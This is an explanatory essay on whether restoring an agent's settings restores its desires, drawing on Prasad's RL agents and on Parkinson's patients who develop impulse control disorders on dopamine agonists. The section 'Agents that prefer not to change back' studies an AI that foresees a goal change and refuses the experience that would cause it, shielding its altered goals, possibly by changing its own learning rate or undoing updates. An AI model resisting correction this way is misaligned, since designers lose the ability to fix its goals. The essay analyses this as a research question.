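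The treated agents chose the larger reward 93% of the time, compared with 73% for agents that had never been anxious. Some unaltered agents may also have settled for the safe reward, after meeting the lava early in ordinary training. Treatment may therefore have done more than return the agents to their original behaviour.

Prasad did not try exposure on the impulsive agents. The obvious equivalent would be a temporary penalty on the near reward, but designing one requires knowing which experience the agent is missing. Identifying that experience is easy in a corridor with two rewards and could be very hard in an AI with thousands of learned goals.

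Some of the paper's data are also in doubt. Prasad writes that the analysis of symptoms included only agents that solved their task at least half the time, but the most depressed agents never moved forward and so could not have solved it. Prasad reproduced depression and addiction in a three-dimensional world, but the main text and the appendix give different numbers of runs and different results for how much the addicted agents moved. Prasad reports no removal test in that world.

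### Experience that changes nothing

Exposure helps only if the agent learns from it. Someone with a phobia of dogs can meet many friendly dogs and remain just as afraid. Some writers use the term "trapped prior" for an expectation that resists evidence this strongly.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* offers an explanation in which a learned predictor that expects a racing heart at the sight of a spider can trigger one. No innate circuit signals that garden spiders are harmless, so the predictor has no error to learn from. The same is true of a critic whose estimate the steering subsystem accepts.

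As with the response to a friend in distress, 22 corrections at α = 0.1 would reduce a fear response from 0.9 to about 0.09. If innate circuits supply a correction on only 1% of encounters with a harmless spider, this reduction would take about 2,200 encounters. If they never supply one, the fear won't fade, no matter how many encounters the person has.

Lowering β would make an agent encounter spiders more often, but it would not help the agent learn more from each encounter. Therapists often start with something mild, such as a photograph, which may work because other signals can override a weaker fear more easily. Prasad's avoidant agents did learn from renewed contact, since nearly all of them recovered once they returned to the feared route. A brain-like AI could both avoid what it fears and learn little from encountering it if a temporary increase in penalties taught it a fear that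 then sustained itself.

### Agents that prefer not to change back

An agent may also avoid an experience because it correctly predicts that the experience would change its desires. Byrnes, for example, has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. It differs from the avoidance trap, in which the agent underestimates what it avoids. An AI could avoid experiences deliberately in this way only if it understood itself well enough to predict how its desires would change.

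Suppose an AI came to value project A while a setting was altered. Its designers restore the setting and expect reward to draw it back to project B. The AI foresees that trying B would bring 1 unit of reward now but make it abandon A, which would be worth 10 units in 20 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, A is worth 8.2 now, so the AI refuses to try B. At γ = 0.8, A is worth only 0.1, so the AI tries B. Restoring a high γ could therefore make an AI more protective of its altered goals. If several settings have changed, it might be better to restore the other settings before γ.

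The same foresight could protect goals that the designers want to keep. Byrnes thinks deliberate incomplete exploration can be good or bad for the designers, depending on which desires it preserves. An AI could also protect its desires more directly by changing its own learning rate, or by building a way to inspect and undo updates. Prasad's simple agents could do none of this, so their recovery is little evidence of whether exposure would work on an AI that wanted to resist it.

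Byrnes expects advanced AI to resist changes to its desires by default, especially when those desires concern the distant future. In his example, someone leading a years-long disarmament project would refuse a drug that would make him content with the world as it is, because the project would suffer. But Byrnes does not think such resistance is inevitable. People often welcome the way their desires change as they get older, and an AI might likewise have desires that lead it to accept or even seek change.

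### Dopamine drugs and compulsive behaviour

The closest human parallel to long-term retuning comes from Parkinson's disease, which gradually reduces dopamine in the brain. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients develop impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour.

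A French study followed 411 people who had had Parkinson's for five years or less, interviewing them annually for up to five years. *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* (Corvol, 2019) reports that 306 of them had no impulse control disorder at the start. Within five years, an estimated 52% of those who had ever taken an agonist developed a disorder (95% interval 42–62%), compared with 12% of those who never had (5–30%). The second estimate is imprecise because 87% of all participants had taken an agonist at some point. According to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s patients may be higher than thought*, only 4 of the 94 new cases were in people who had never taken an agonist.

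Higher average doses and longer treatment were each linked to more disorders. Levodopa also raises dopamine but was not strongly linked to the disorders, so the risk seems to depend on how a drug acts and not just on how much dopamine activity it adds.

Estimates of how many patients have a disorder at any one time vary. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a disorder in 15% of agonist users in Luxembourg and 7% of other patients. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson’s disease* cites a large study in which the share stayed between 26.5% and 29.3% for two years. In the French study, the share rose from 20% to 33% over five years. New cases alone would have raised it to about 57%, so many people must have recovered or left the study.

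Parkinson's disease itself could contribute to these disorders, but it can't be the whole explanation, because they also occur in people who take dopamine agonists for prolactinoma, a usually benign tumour of the pituitary gland. *Treatment of Prolactinoma* reports impulse control disorders in 8–25% of these patients. The French study may overestimate how common the disorders are, because its participants were relatively young, at 62 on average. Younger patients are more likely both to receive agonists and to develop these disorders, according to the American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018).

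### What happens when patients stop

The French researchers followed 30 people with impulse control disorders who stopped taking agonists. After a year, half no longer had a disorder. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

This recovery is slower than a simple learning model would suggest. Suppose a drug makes an agent learn three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones, so that it values a 50% chance of winning 1 at 0.75 and prefers it to a sure 0.6. If both learning rates then return to 0.1, the agent's value for the gamble falls below 0.6 after about nine more gambles on average. Like Prasad's addicted agents, it keeps gambling, so it keeps getting the experience it needs to correct that value. Nobody knows which setting agonists change in people, but the slow recovery suggests that it involves more than relearning a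 single value after the setting is restored.

Reducing the dose seems to help less than stopping. In an earlier analysis of the French group, Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017, *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use with impulse control*) found that disorders remained common among people who had reduced their dose, even by more than half. The excess over people who had never used agonists lost statistical significance only among those who stopped.

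This could mean that desires outlast the dose that produced them, but a threshold would produce the same result. If a full dose multiplied one drive by 4 and half a dose multiplied it by 2.5, both would exceed a threshold of 1.5, and the person would behave the same way on either dose. Doctors are also more likely to reduce the dose for patients who already have a disorder, which would make the lower dose look less effective than it is.

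Some patients improve without stopping dopamine agonists, so recovery after stopping can't all be credited to the change in treatment. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease and RBD* reports on 28 patients interviewed again after a median of about 16 months. Half had less severe symptoms, 29% had worse ones, and the rest were unchanged. Only one of the 23 taking agonists had stopped completely between the interviews, although four patients had stopped shortly before the first interview.

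Longer follow-up looks less encouraging, but most of those patients probably stayed on the agonist. In *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues followed 78 patients with an impulse control disorder for an average of 4.4 years, and 54% still had one at the end. Doctors considered stopping the agonist for only 19% of the 78, and more than halving the dose for 13%. Treatment changes had a downside, since slowed movement worsened in 22% of these patients, compared with 8.5% of a group without a disorder at the start.

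The most direct test of changing the drug is a trial in which 50 patients with impulse control disorder switched from a dopamine agonist to levodopa. *Behavioural and trait changes in parkinsonian patients with impulse control disorder* reports that their compulsive behaviour had clearly decreased after 12 weeks, but their personality traits, including anxiety, anger and obsessiveness, had not changed significantly. Those traits might be a lasting effect of the drug, or they might have existed before treatment and made the patients more vulnerable to the disorder. Everyone knew about the switch and no comparison group stayed on the agonist, so expectations and ordinary fluctuation could explain part of the improvement.

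Withdrawal makes recovery harder to judge. Pötter-Nerger, Löhle and Höglinger (2024), in *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, estimate that 15–24% of patients who reduce or stop dopamine agonists develop a withdrawal syndrome, which can include anxiety, depression, pain and cravings. Levodopa does not relieve it. In one group of patients with the syndrome, 61% recovered within six months, 23% took more than a year, and 15% could not stop the drug. People with impulse control disorders are at higher risk of the syndrome. A patient who loses interest in gambling during withdrawal may have lost interest in most other things too, and could appear cured when they are not.

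Withdrawal also shows that a brain that has adapted to an agonist over years does not immediately return to its earlier state when the drug is stopped, whereas an engineer can set γ back to exactly 0.99. Restarting the agonist usually relieves withdrawal but often brings back the impulse control disorder, even at a low dose. The old desires may have survived, so that a low dose was enough to reactivate them, or the same people may be vulnerable each time they take the drug. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing what patients want before treatment, during it and long after it ends.
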